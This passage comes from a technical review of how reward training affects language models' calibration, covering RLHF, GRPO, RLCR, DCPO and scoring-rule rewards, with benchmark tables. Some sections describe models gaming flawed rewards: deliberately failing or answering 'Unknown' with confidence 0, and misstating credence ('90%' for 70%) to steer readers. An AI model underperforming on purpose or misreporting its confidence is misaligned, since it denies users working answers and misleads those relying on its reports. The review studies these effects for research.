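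They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even the smallest. When the same models reasoned step by step on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often led the others by only a small margin. Reasoning can therefore worsen calibration even without reward training, which complicates any comparison between a pretrained model that answers at once and a trained one that reasons first.

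### Reward models that favor confident answers

In RLHF, a reward model predicts raters' preferences. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked whether reward models favor high stated confidence for its own sake.

They began with two pairs of public models, each pair made up of one version from before preference training and one from after. The later model in one pair was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The later model in the other was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Each model answered commonsense questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions used a range of ratings, while the later ones mostly gave ratings near the top.

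Next they took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set with a preferred ("chosen") answer and a worse ("rejected") one for each question. They made two versions of each answer, one with a random confidence of 7 to 10 and one with a random confidence of 0 to 3, and recorded which version the reward model scored higher. The table shows the results, before and after a repair described below, for the reward model they later used to train Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

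| Comparison | Outcome counted | Original reward model | Repaired reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected answer, no confidence stated | Chosen answer wins | 83% | 82% |
| Chosen answer with low confidence against rejected answer with high | Chosen answer wins | 48% | 69% |
| Same chosen answer with high and low confidence | High confidence wins | 97% | 64% |
| Same rejected answer with high and low confidence | High confidence wins | 94% | 38% |

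The last row matters most. The original reward model reasonably favored high confidence on good answers, but it favored high confidence almost as strongly on bad ones. Swapping the confidence labels was enough to make it choose between good and bad answers at about chance.

Leng and colleagues tried to repair the reward model by training it further on pairs that favored high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. When no confidence was stated, it still distinguished good answers from bad as well as before. But the repair was partial, because the reward model now favored low confidence on more than a third of the good answers.

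To see what this does to a language model, they trained several versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B from the same starting points. These are the results for Llama 3 on the commonsense questions when it answered without reasoning:

| Training | Success rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.718 | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| PPO, never asked for confidence | 0.764 | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO, sometimes asked, original reward model | 0.775 | 0.222 | 0.51 |
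| PPO, sometimes asked, repaired reward model | 0.771 | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO, sometimes asked, adjusted reward | 0.770 | 0.046 | 0.58 |

The runs in the third and fourth rows used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model, so comparing them isolates its effect. ECE was lower with the repaired reward model in all 24 comparisons, which covered two language models, six sets of questions and two styles of prompt.

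The original reward model also produced nearly the behavior that the previous section derived for raters who like confidence and never check. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its success rate plus its ECE. For Llama 3 in the third row, that sum is 0.997. On all six question sets, answered without reasoning, the sum was between 0.99 and 1, so its confidence was near-certain on almost every question. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52. Mistral changed in the same way, but less.

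The "adjusted reward" in the last row leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence *s* from the answer, scores what remains as *R*, and compares *R* with a running average *A* of recent scores. The model then receives

*R* + 2(*R* − *A*)(*s* − 0.5).

This formula is linear in *s*, so an ideal reward-maximizer would state a confidence of 1 when it expected an above-average score and 0 otherwise, whatever its exact credence. The trained model didn't go to those extremes, and its ECE was the lowest in the table. But its AUROC was no better than before RLHF, so its confidence had fallen to a more suitable level but didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Neither method helped much on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, when Llama 3 had to answer without writing out its steps. It got only about one problem in ten right, and its ECE stayed at 0.80 or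 above.

These experiments show a bias in reward models, which is not quite the same as a bias in people. Leng and colleagues point out that the data used to train reward models seldom contains stated confidence scores. The reward models may have learned from raters to prefer an assured tone, then extended that preference to numerical scores, which the raters rarely saw.

### Sharpening of the output distribution

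Training can also concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, even if nobody rewards it for sounding sure. Nakkiran and colleagues ran the cleanest test of this, because they measured confidence by sampling instead of asking the model for a number. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B: one with only pretraining, one that also had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers under the same next-token loss, and one that then went through DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since only DPO lacks a strictly proper loss. The test is imperfect because the DPO stage introduced new data as well as a new objective.

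The most detailed evidence on the correctness-only reward comes from Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This method samples several responses to each question, here eight, and rewards each one according to how it compares with the group's average. During training, the model's mean confidence on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

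To measure overconfidence separately from ECE, they used only the groups of answers where confidence exceeded the success rate, and called the result the positive calibration error. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. Their other averages tell a more complicated story:

| Measure of confidence | Stage | Success rate | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
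|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before | 0.490 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.80 |
| Token probability | After | 0.604 | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.75 |
| Verbalized | Before | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.61 |
| Verbalized | After | 0.574 | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.53 |

ECE fell on both measures, and verbalized overconfidence fell too. Only the overconfidence of the token probabilities rose. The paper's formula for overconfidence, the positive calibration error, adds up only some of the gaps that make up ECE, so it could never be larger than ECE. But the published value after training is much larger, which suggests that Ma and colleagues averaged over the overconfident groups alone. Such an average can rise even while the number of overconfident answers falls.

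Correctness-only training made Qwen3-8B more confident, but it also raised the model's accuracy by enough to shrink the overall gap between the two. In further tests on Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Qwen3-14B, ECE fell in nine of ten comparisons. It is therefore too strong to say that correctness-only training ruins calibration. Qwen3-8B's discrimination did get worse on both measures, so users had a harder time telling which of its answers to trust, even though more of them were right.

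Ma and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to mode collapse, in which a model comes to give a single response almost every time. For one question, the expected reward is the total probability of all the correct responses. This is linear in the probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where one response has probability 1. They conclude that training drives the model towards a single correct response. A network also treats similar questions similarly, so it will be nearly as certain on a new question, where its response may be wrong.

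The argument needs the reward to require collapse, but the first step shows only that the reward permits it. A linear function can have its maximum at several corners at once, and then every mixture of them is just as good. If three responses are correct, a model that gives each a third of the time gets the same reward as one that always gives the first. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that any distribution over correct responses is optimal.

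The path training takes is a better explanation. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to one correct response, 0.2 to another, and 0.4 to a wrong one. If correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, its expected reward is 0.6. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, each response has its own score, and each training step changes that score in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and 0.6. The changes are 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the first correct response, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the second, and −0.24 for the wrong one. The more probable correct response's score rises twice as fast, although both correct responses earn the same reward. Ma and colleagues also trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common safeguard that would have slowed this effect.

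When all eight responses to a question are wrong, each one's reward equals the group's average, so GRPO makes no change. The model's overconfidence on questions it always fails must therefore come from generalizing beyond the answers that were rewarded on other questions, as Ma and colleagues' remark about similar questions implies.

### Stated confidence that the reward ignores

The verbalized rows of the same table isolate a different effect. Ma and colleagues trained the GRPO model on the original problems and asked for its confidence only when they tested it, so no reward depended on the stated number and any change in it was a side effect. Average stated confidence, estimated by adding ECE to the success rate, rose from about 0.90 to 0.95, and its AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, close to chance. In Damani and colleagues' model, the AUROC of stated confidence was also at chance level after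 correctness-only training.

Leng and colleagues got similar results with plain PPO, which also didn't involve asking models for their confidence during training. They describe PPO as making calibration worse, but ECE was lower after it in 13 of their 24 comparisons. Success rates had mostly gone up. The sum of success rate and ECE, however, rose in all 24, by about one percentage point on average. The rise was small partly because the sum was already between 0.86 and almost 1 before any RLHF, which left little room to rise. Much of these models' stated overconfidence must have come from earlier training, perhaps from example answers written in an assured style.

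The chat format may add to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when a user supplies it.

### Repairs and their limits

A temperature adjustment works when training has sharpened every answer by about the same amount. It can't restore information that training has removed. With two options per question, it keeps all the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change. It also acts on token probabilities, so it can't directly correct a confidence number that the model writes out.

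In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning restored the calibration of Qwen3-4B on seven benchmarks, as we would expect if the next-token loss produced the calibration in the first place. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise used fine-tuning to reduce the overconfidence of a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. But as developers fine-tune models further for better performance, the models enter what the paper calls the "non-calibratable regime", where keeping calibration error low requires an explicit penalty for it in the training loss.

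Ma and colleagues tried to fix their GRPO model's calibration with a small separate network that predicted correctness from the token probabilities. This reduced the positive calibration error from 0.362 to 0.222, but ECE rose slightly, to 0.271, and AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.58. They take this as a sign that reinforcement learning had distorted the model's internal representations, although a poor predictor would give the same result.

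### Frontier models in 2026

The experiments that isolate the effect of a particular reward all used open models with no more than 14 billion parameters, because outsiders can retrain these models and read their probabilities. Outsiders can usually only ask the leading commercial models to state their confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

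| Model or person | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing at 25% | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing at 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%, and was badly overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. But Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Part of the test favors caution, since a quarter of the questions are about things a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Even so, a commercial model can be underconfident after full post-training.

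Two models from later in the year differ just as much. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents answering questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Each condition had about 120 answers, so chance alone would move that success rate by only three or four points. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

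A model's stated probabilities can still be useful when its confidence is high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability of success for each. They removed 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, well above chance, even though nobody had solved these problems and the model had already screened them for difficulty.

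None of these three studies compares a model with its own pretrained version, so they don't show whether approval, correctness or anything else in post-training caused the differences. But even models from the same company differed so much that the results are evidence against the idea that such training always produces the same overconfidence.

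## Does training on a scoring rule give better reports than training on success?

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) adds a Brier penalty to the correctness-only reward. In theory, this should teach a model to report its credence honestly. In experiments, it makes stated confidence much more accurate on tasks like those used in training, but the improvement is smaller on unfamiliar tasks. Researchers disagree about how much it lowers the success rate.

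### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs containing the facts needed for each question, so the model could answer some questions only from memory or by guessing. One copy was rewarded only for correctness. The other was trained with RLCR and had to write an analysis of its uncertainty and state its confidence after each answer. They then tested both copies on new HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar sets of trivia, science, commonsense and mathematics questions.

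| Model | HotpotQA success rate | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar tasks: success rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

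On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error, while the success rate fell by about one point. Most of the improvement in Brier score came from lowering confidence to a suitable level. The score was 0.37 with the correctness-only reward and 0.21 with RLCR, but a model that stated 62% on every question would have scored about 0.235. On the unfamiliar tasks, correctness-only training made the model's calibration worse, while RLCR halved the original error to an ECE of 0.21, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is still large.

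The classifier in the third row is a second copy of the model, trained to predict whether the first copy's answers were right. It did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, so a developer who only wants a usable probability doesn't have to reward the model's own report. On unfamiliar tasks, it was worse than RLCR at separating right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is also uneven, because the classifier requires training and running a second large model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for comparisons between scoring-rule training and external calibrators that use the same data, model and amount of computation.

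The RLCR model had different instructions from the correctness-only model as well as a different reward. To separate the two effects, Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty at test time, which lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the difference in ECE.

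Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics, the correctness-only reward gave an ECE of 0.26 and a success rate of 72.9%, while RLCR gave an ECE of 0.10 and a success rate of 72.7%. A third version was first trained to imitate 500 uncertainty analyses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. It had the lowest ECE of the three on both mathematics and unfamiliar tasks, but its success rate on unfamiliar tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. They suspect that the imitation stage made the model lose other skills.

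If a question has only one right answer, a model's stated confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 1. For example, it shouldn't be 60% sure of rain and 60% sure of no rain. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's sums clustered around 1. On unfamiliar tasks, both models' sums exceeded 1, though RLCR's were closer. Training on a strictly proper scoring rule therefore did not reliably prevent this inconsistency on new tasks.

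### When the scoring rule counts for too much

Tan and colleagues tested whether models really learn to answer wrongly on purpose to improve their calibration. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on four sets of questions with 13 different rewards. The table gives success rates for six of the rewards. The HotpotQA columns are for a version with paragraphs removed, and the last reward averages Kalai and colleagues' exam score over all thresholds, weighted equally.

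| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, medium | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 32.3% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus the log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 38.0% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
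| Equally likely thresholds | 31.7% | 22.6% | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% |

When trained on the Brier score alone, the model got almost nothing right on any set. Doubling the Brier term in RLCR produced the selective failure that theory predicts, but only on the altered HotpotQA questions. The success rate there fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, a model trained on a flawed reward might answer "Unknown" with confidence 0.

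The trained model didn't follow the ideal cutoff, a credence of one half. It kept trying on hard BigMath problems, where it succeeded about a third of the time, and gave up on all of DeepMath, including easy problems it could have solved more than half the time. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when a model will exploit such a reward. Perhaps a model can fail selectively only if it recognizes hard questions in advance. That is easier when a paragraph is missing than when a mathematics problem turns out to be difficult.

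RLCR's success rate stayed within about two percentage points of that of correctness-only training on every set and difficulty level. The log score didn't hurt the success rate either when Tan and colleagues reduced its weight to about 0.19. But the equally-likely-thresholds reward lowered the success rate on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, even though in theory it never rewards giving up.

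A weaker incentive to be right may explain this loss. At a stated confidence *r*, RLCR gives 2*r* more reward for a right answer than for a wrong one, while the equally-likely-thresholds reward gives −ln(1 − *r*) more. At a confidence of 0.4, these differences are 0.8 and 0.51, compared with 1 for the correctness-only reward. All three rewards favor the best answer, but a model that reports low confidence on hard problems gets a weaker signal to improve on them. An ideal reward-maximizer would respond to any positive difference, so this explanation assumes that optimization is imperfect.

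The rewards also shifted confidence roughly as predicted. In these experiments, unlike in Damani and colleagues' comparison, the model stated a confidence under every reward, including correctness-only. Correctness-only training still gave the most overconfident reports. Rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence gave less overconfident reports, with one exception that Tan and colleagues attribute to badly formatted answers.

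### The cost in success rate

Ma and colleagues argue that an overconfident model can't improve at either success or calibration without getting worse at the other. If its confident answers are more often right, then training that makes right answers more likely also makes confident answers more likely. This raises the average confidence of a model that was already too confident.

But the proof compares confidence with a fixed success rate, even though training raises that rate. Suppose a model's average confidence is 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones. Turning ten wrong answers in every hundred into right ones raises its average confidence by one percentage point and its success rate by ten, so the gap between them shrinks by nine points. In general, if the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers is *d*, a rise of δ in the success rate narrows the gap by δ(1 −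 *d*). Since *d* can't exceed 1, the gap never widens. The argument is right that confidence will rise, but this need not increase the calibration error.

Ma and colleagues have stronger evidence from experiments. In their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), the model writes its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. The reward for correctness changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward changes only those of the confidence tokens. The confidence reward is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target mixes the answer's correctness (1 or 0) with the success rate across a group of responses to the same question. This rate is a less noisy measure of the question's difficulty than a single answer's correctness.

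Qwen3-8B was trained with each method, and the results were averaged over five mathematics tests. The model trained only on correctness appears twice because asking it to state its confidence at test time lowered its success rate.

| Training | Success rate | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only, not asked for confidence | 60.4% | n/a |
| Correctness-only, asked for confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
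| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation of tokens | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last two rows support separating the rewards, since both success and calibration got worse without it. They don't show that a strictly proper rule is at fault, because DCPO's confidence reward isn't strictly proper, as Tan and colleagues point out. Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of being right, can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and is scored against a target that weights the two parts equally. The target is 0.85 if the answer is right and 0.35 if it is wrong. The average absolute difference from the target is smallest at the median, so the best report is 0.85 rather than 0.7. Despite this worse incentive, DCPO gave more informative reports in practice. Ma and colleagues found that its confidences were varied, while RLCR's bunched at the extremes.

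RLCR's average accuracy was 3.9 points lower than that of the correctness-only model that wasn't asked for a confidence, but only 0.9 points lower than that of the one that was. Compared with the latter, RLCR did better on three of the five tests and worse on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each edition has only 30 problems, so the largest loss, from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 edition, is about two problems. The five tests count equally in the average, so these two small ones affect it a lot.

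Two later papers also compared the rewards. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the same model as Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, on problems from the same collection. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) used two sizes of Qwen3 and a mixture of mathematics and HotpotQA questions.

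| Experiment | Correctness-only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Ma and colleagues, 8 billion, five mathematics tests, asked for confidence | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, 8 billion, eight mathematics tests | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| He and colleagues, 4 billion, eight mixed tests | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| He and colleagues, 30 billion, eight mixed tests | 64.0% | 64.2% |

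The differences are about one point in either direction. In Wang and colleagues' rerun, DCPO had a success rate of 64.7%, slightly below RLCR's. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR to models that give several answers, each with its own confidence, by averaging the Brier scores over the answers. They too found small differences in both directions on medical, HotpotQA and programming questions.

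The evidence therefore doesn't support a general conflict between success and calibration. But RLCR can reduce success more on particular tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Ma and colleagues measured success rates of 26.7% with RLCR, 31.4% with DCPO and 32.0% with the correctness-only reward.

### How the training algorithm distorts the reward

A strictly proper reward can still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm alters it. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to He and colleagues, Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec showed in 2025 that leaving out the division reduces overconfidence.

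To see how the division can do harm, suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, and a model's two sampled forecasts for it are 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, the Brier penalties are 0.09 and 0.01, so the bolder forecast is better by 0.08. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.81, and the bolder forecast is worse by 0.32. On average the bolder forecast does worse by

0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04,

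so training on these differences favors the honest report. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns every difference into +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse one. The bolder forecast now gets +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, an average of +0.4, and training favors exaggeration. The Brier score discourages overconfidence by making rare large losses outweigh frequent small gains, and the division removes the difference in size.

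The example applies most directly to forecasts of events, where every response in a group is scored against the same outcome. The effect is more complicated when a model answers questions, because some responses in a group may be right and others wrong.

Wang and colleagues identify a different obstacle, the narrow range of confidences that models give before this training. In three open models, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model samples, so a model that almost never outputs 0.5 has little chance to learn when 0.5 would be right.

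The proof relies on the same effect that makes common responses more common. The push towards a stated number is the probability that the model states it times how far its expected reward exceeds the average. Suppose an answer has a 0.5 chance of being right, and the model says 0.9 on 98% of tries and 0.5 on the rest. The push towards 0.5 is 0.02 × 0.157, or about 0.003. If the model said each number half the time, the push would be 0.04, about 13 times as strong. The reward function and the best report, 0.5, are the same in both cases.

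When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its expected calibration error fell, but its AUROC didn't improve, because the model moved between a few favored confidence levels without learning to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each one a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness. It then selects equal numbers of responses for each target value, so the model sees the whole range. The model learns to state the target confidence for all the selected responses, but learns to imitate the reasoning only in the correct ones.

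| Training | Mathematics: success rate | ECE | AUROC | General reasoning: success rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.73 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.71 |

Starting from CalibSFT also lowered ECE and raised AUROC for DCPO and three other methods. On the general reasoning tests, which were unlike the training problems, it reduced RLCR's ECE by about two fifths without any change in the reward.

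### Five strictly proper rules

Rewards with the same ideal report may train different models if the training algorithm and the starting point matter. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested this on questions about real events, such as whether a ceasefire or a particular election result would occur by a given date. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others. For each question, the model saw only news published before a cutoff date and stated the probability of the event. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards to preserve the scoring rules' incentives.

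All five rules are strictly proper but weight decision cutoffs differently. The two "beta" rules weight cutoffs between 0 and 1 along a bell-like curve, which gives the most weight to low cutoffs in Beta(2,8) and to cutoffs near one half in Beta(8,8).

| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | ECE | AUROC | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
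| None | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who predicted 28.5% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The models trained on each of the five rewards all beat that score and the untrained model's. Four of the five scored within about 0.003 of each other. Beta(8,8) did worst, perhaps because most of these events were unlikely and it puts about 1,300 times as much weight on a cutoff of 0.5 as on one of 0.1. It is still strictly proper, but in practice it acts almost like a single threshold at 0.5 and does little to correct a forecast of 0.2 that should have been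 0.1.

The table comes from one training run per reward, so small differences may be due to chance. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each, the Brier-trained models were no longer ahead. The log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the two groups had the same average AUROC. The log-trained models remained better calibrated on average, with an ECE of 0.043 against 0.066, though one of their three runs was no better calibrated than the Brier-trained ones.

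A statistical model that splits forecasting error into bias, noise and lack of information showed a clearer difference between the two. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low, noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, and information is variation that tracks it. Across the three seeds, the Brier-trained models had more information but also more noise and bias. This could matter to users because averaging many forecasts reduces noise but doesn't add information. The experiment had no model trained only on success. The rewards led to responses of very different lengths, so the models used different amounts of computation.

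### Training on decisions

A developer can also reward the decisions that a model's credence guides, without asking the model to report the credence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, using the exam scoring of Kalai and colleagues. They gave Qwen3-4B a randomly chosen threshold *t* with each mathematics problem.

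The model didn't learn to use the threshold. It declined to answer about as often at every threshold, and too often even at zero, where a wrong answer carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the noise from training on many thresholds at once. They had more success when they had the model state its confidence and rewarded it with the average of rescaled exam scores over all thresholds, which is exactly the RLCR reward. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the resulting model had a Brier score of 0.161, compared with 0.518 for a model trained only on correctness, and its success rate was slightly higher.

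The model trained only on mathematics, but its confidence also became better calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Wu and colleagues describe this calibration as a transferable skill. The transfer was limited, since a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.46, down from 0.82, for a model that got only about 6% of the questions right.

He and colleagues traced the original failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a model gives eight responses to a problem, declining in two and answering wrongly in six. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. After the division, declining gets about +1.73 and a wrong answer about −0.58 at both thresholds, so the training signal doesn't depend on the size of the penalty. The size affects the signal only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and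 refusals, and such groups were rare.

They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where large penalties made training unstable. Their 4-billion-parameter model then declined more questions as the threshold rose, from about 19% at 0.1 to 49% at 0.9, and its success rate on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The single-model failure therefore came from the training method, not the reward.

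This allows a direct comparison between rewarding decisions and rewarding a stated probability. He and colleagues scored each model at ten thresholds *t* from 0 to 0.9. A right answer received 1 − *t* points, a wrong one −*t* and declining 0. They counted the RLCR model as declining whenever its stated confidence was below *t*.

| Training | Average score, 4 billion parameters | Average score, 30 billion parameters |
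|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| RLCR | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Decisions at stated thresholds | 0.214 | 0.261 |

Both methods beat correctness-only training, and each beat the other at one of the two model sizes. Theory predicts roughly this result, because the RLCR reward is twice this score averaged over all thresholds. The decision-trained model had finer control. On competition problems, its behavior changed gradually as the threshold moved in steps of 0.01, while the RLCR model stated only multiples of 0.1. But the decision-trained model never states a probability, so a user can't tell from one answer how sure it was. Neither method solved the problem of obscure facts. On SimpleQA, the success rate on answered questions fell short of the threshold by 37 to 40 points on average, for all three kinds of training and both model sizes.

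Another approach rewards a text for its effect on readers. Damani and colleagues describe a method by Elias Stengel-Eskin and others in which the reward depends on how confident a speaker sounds to a listener. Neil Band and colleagues (2024) score the forecasts that readers make after reading a text. This extends scoring rules to ordinary prose, which may express uncertainty with words such as "probably" instead of numbers.

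With a strictly proper score, the best text is the one that leads readers to the model's own credence, even if the text states a different number. Suppose readers have learned to distrust the model and treat its "90%" as 70%. If the model's credence is 70%, it should write "90%". Readers then end up with the right forecast, but the text misstates the model's credence. If readers interpret the same words differently, no single text can give all of them the model's credence.

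Rewarding a forecaster for betting profit would be the most literal way to train it on practical success. A search found no experiments that train one model on profit and another on a scoring rule. Researchers have instead used profit to test trained models. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) simulated one-share bets on Polymarket, a prediction market, with two models already fine-tuned on the outcomes of events. They made hypothetical profits of $52 and $54 on stakes of about $430, far more than the other models in the simulation.

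If a model saw the market price first and was rewarded for its profit on one-share bets, its reward would depend only on which side of the price its forecast fell. At a price of 60 cents, forecasts of 0.61 and 0.99 would earn the same. The exact forecast would matter if the price were random and unknown to the model when it made its forecast, as in Levinstein's bet, or if the size of the bet depended on the forecast. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) uses thousands of AI-generated forecasts to study betting strategies derived from proper scoring rules. These strategies beat standard rules of thumb, but which one did best depended on patterns in the model's forecasts.

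## Do models act on the confidence they report?

A scoring rule gives a stated probability the same score whether or not the number affects anything else the model does. If a medical model reports a 20% chance of kidney disease for each patient in a group, and 20% of them have it, the reports are well calibrated even if the model would have recommended the same tests had it reported 2% or 90%. On the accuracy-first view, such a report can be good even though it has no effect on the model's choices. On the practical view, it hardly expresses a credence at all, because the purpose of credences is to guide choices.

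Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein draw on both views in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They set four conditions for counting a model's internal state as a belief, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, the state should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule.
- Coherence: the state should roughly obey the probability axioms, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change it.
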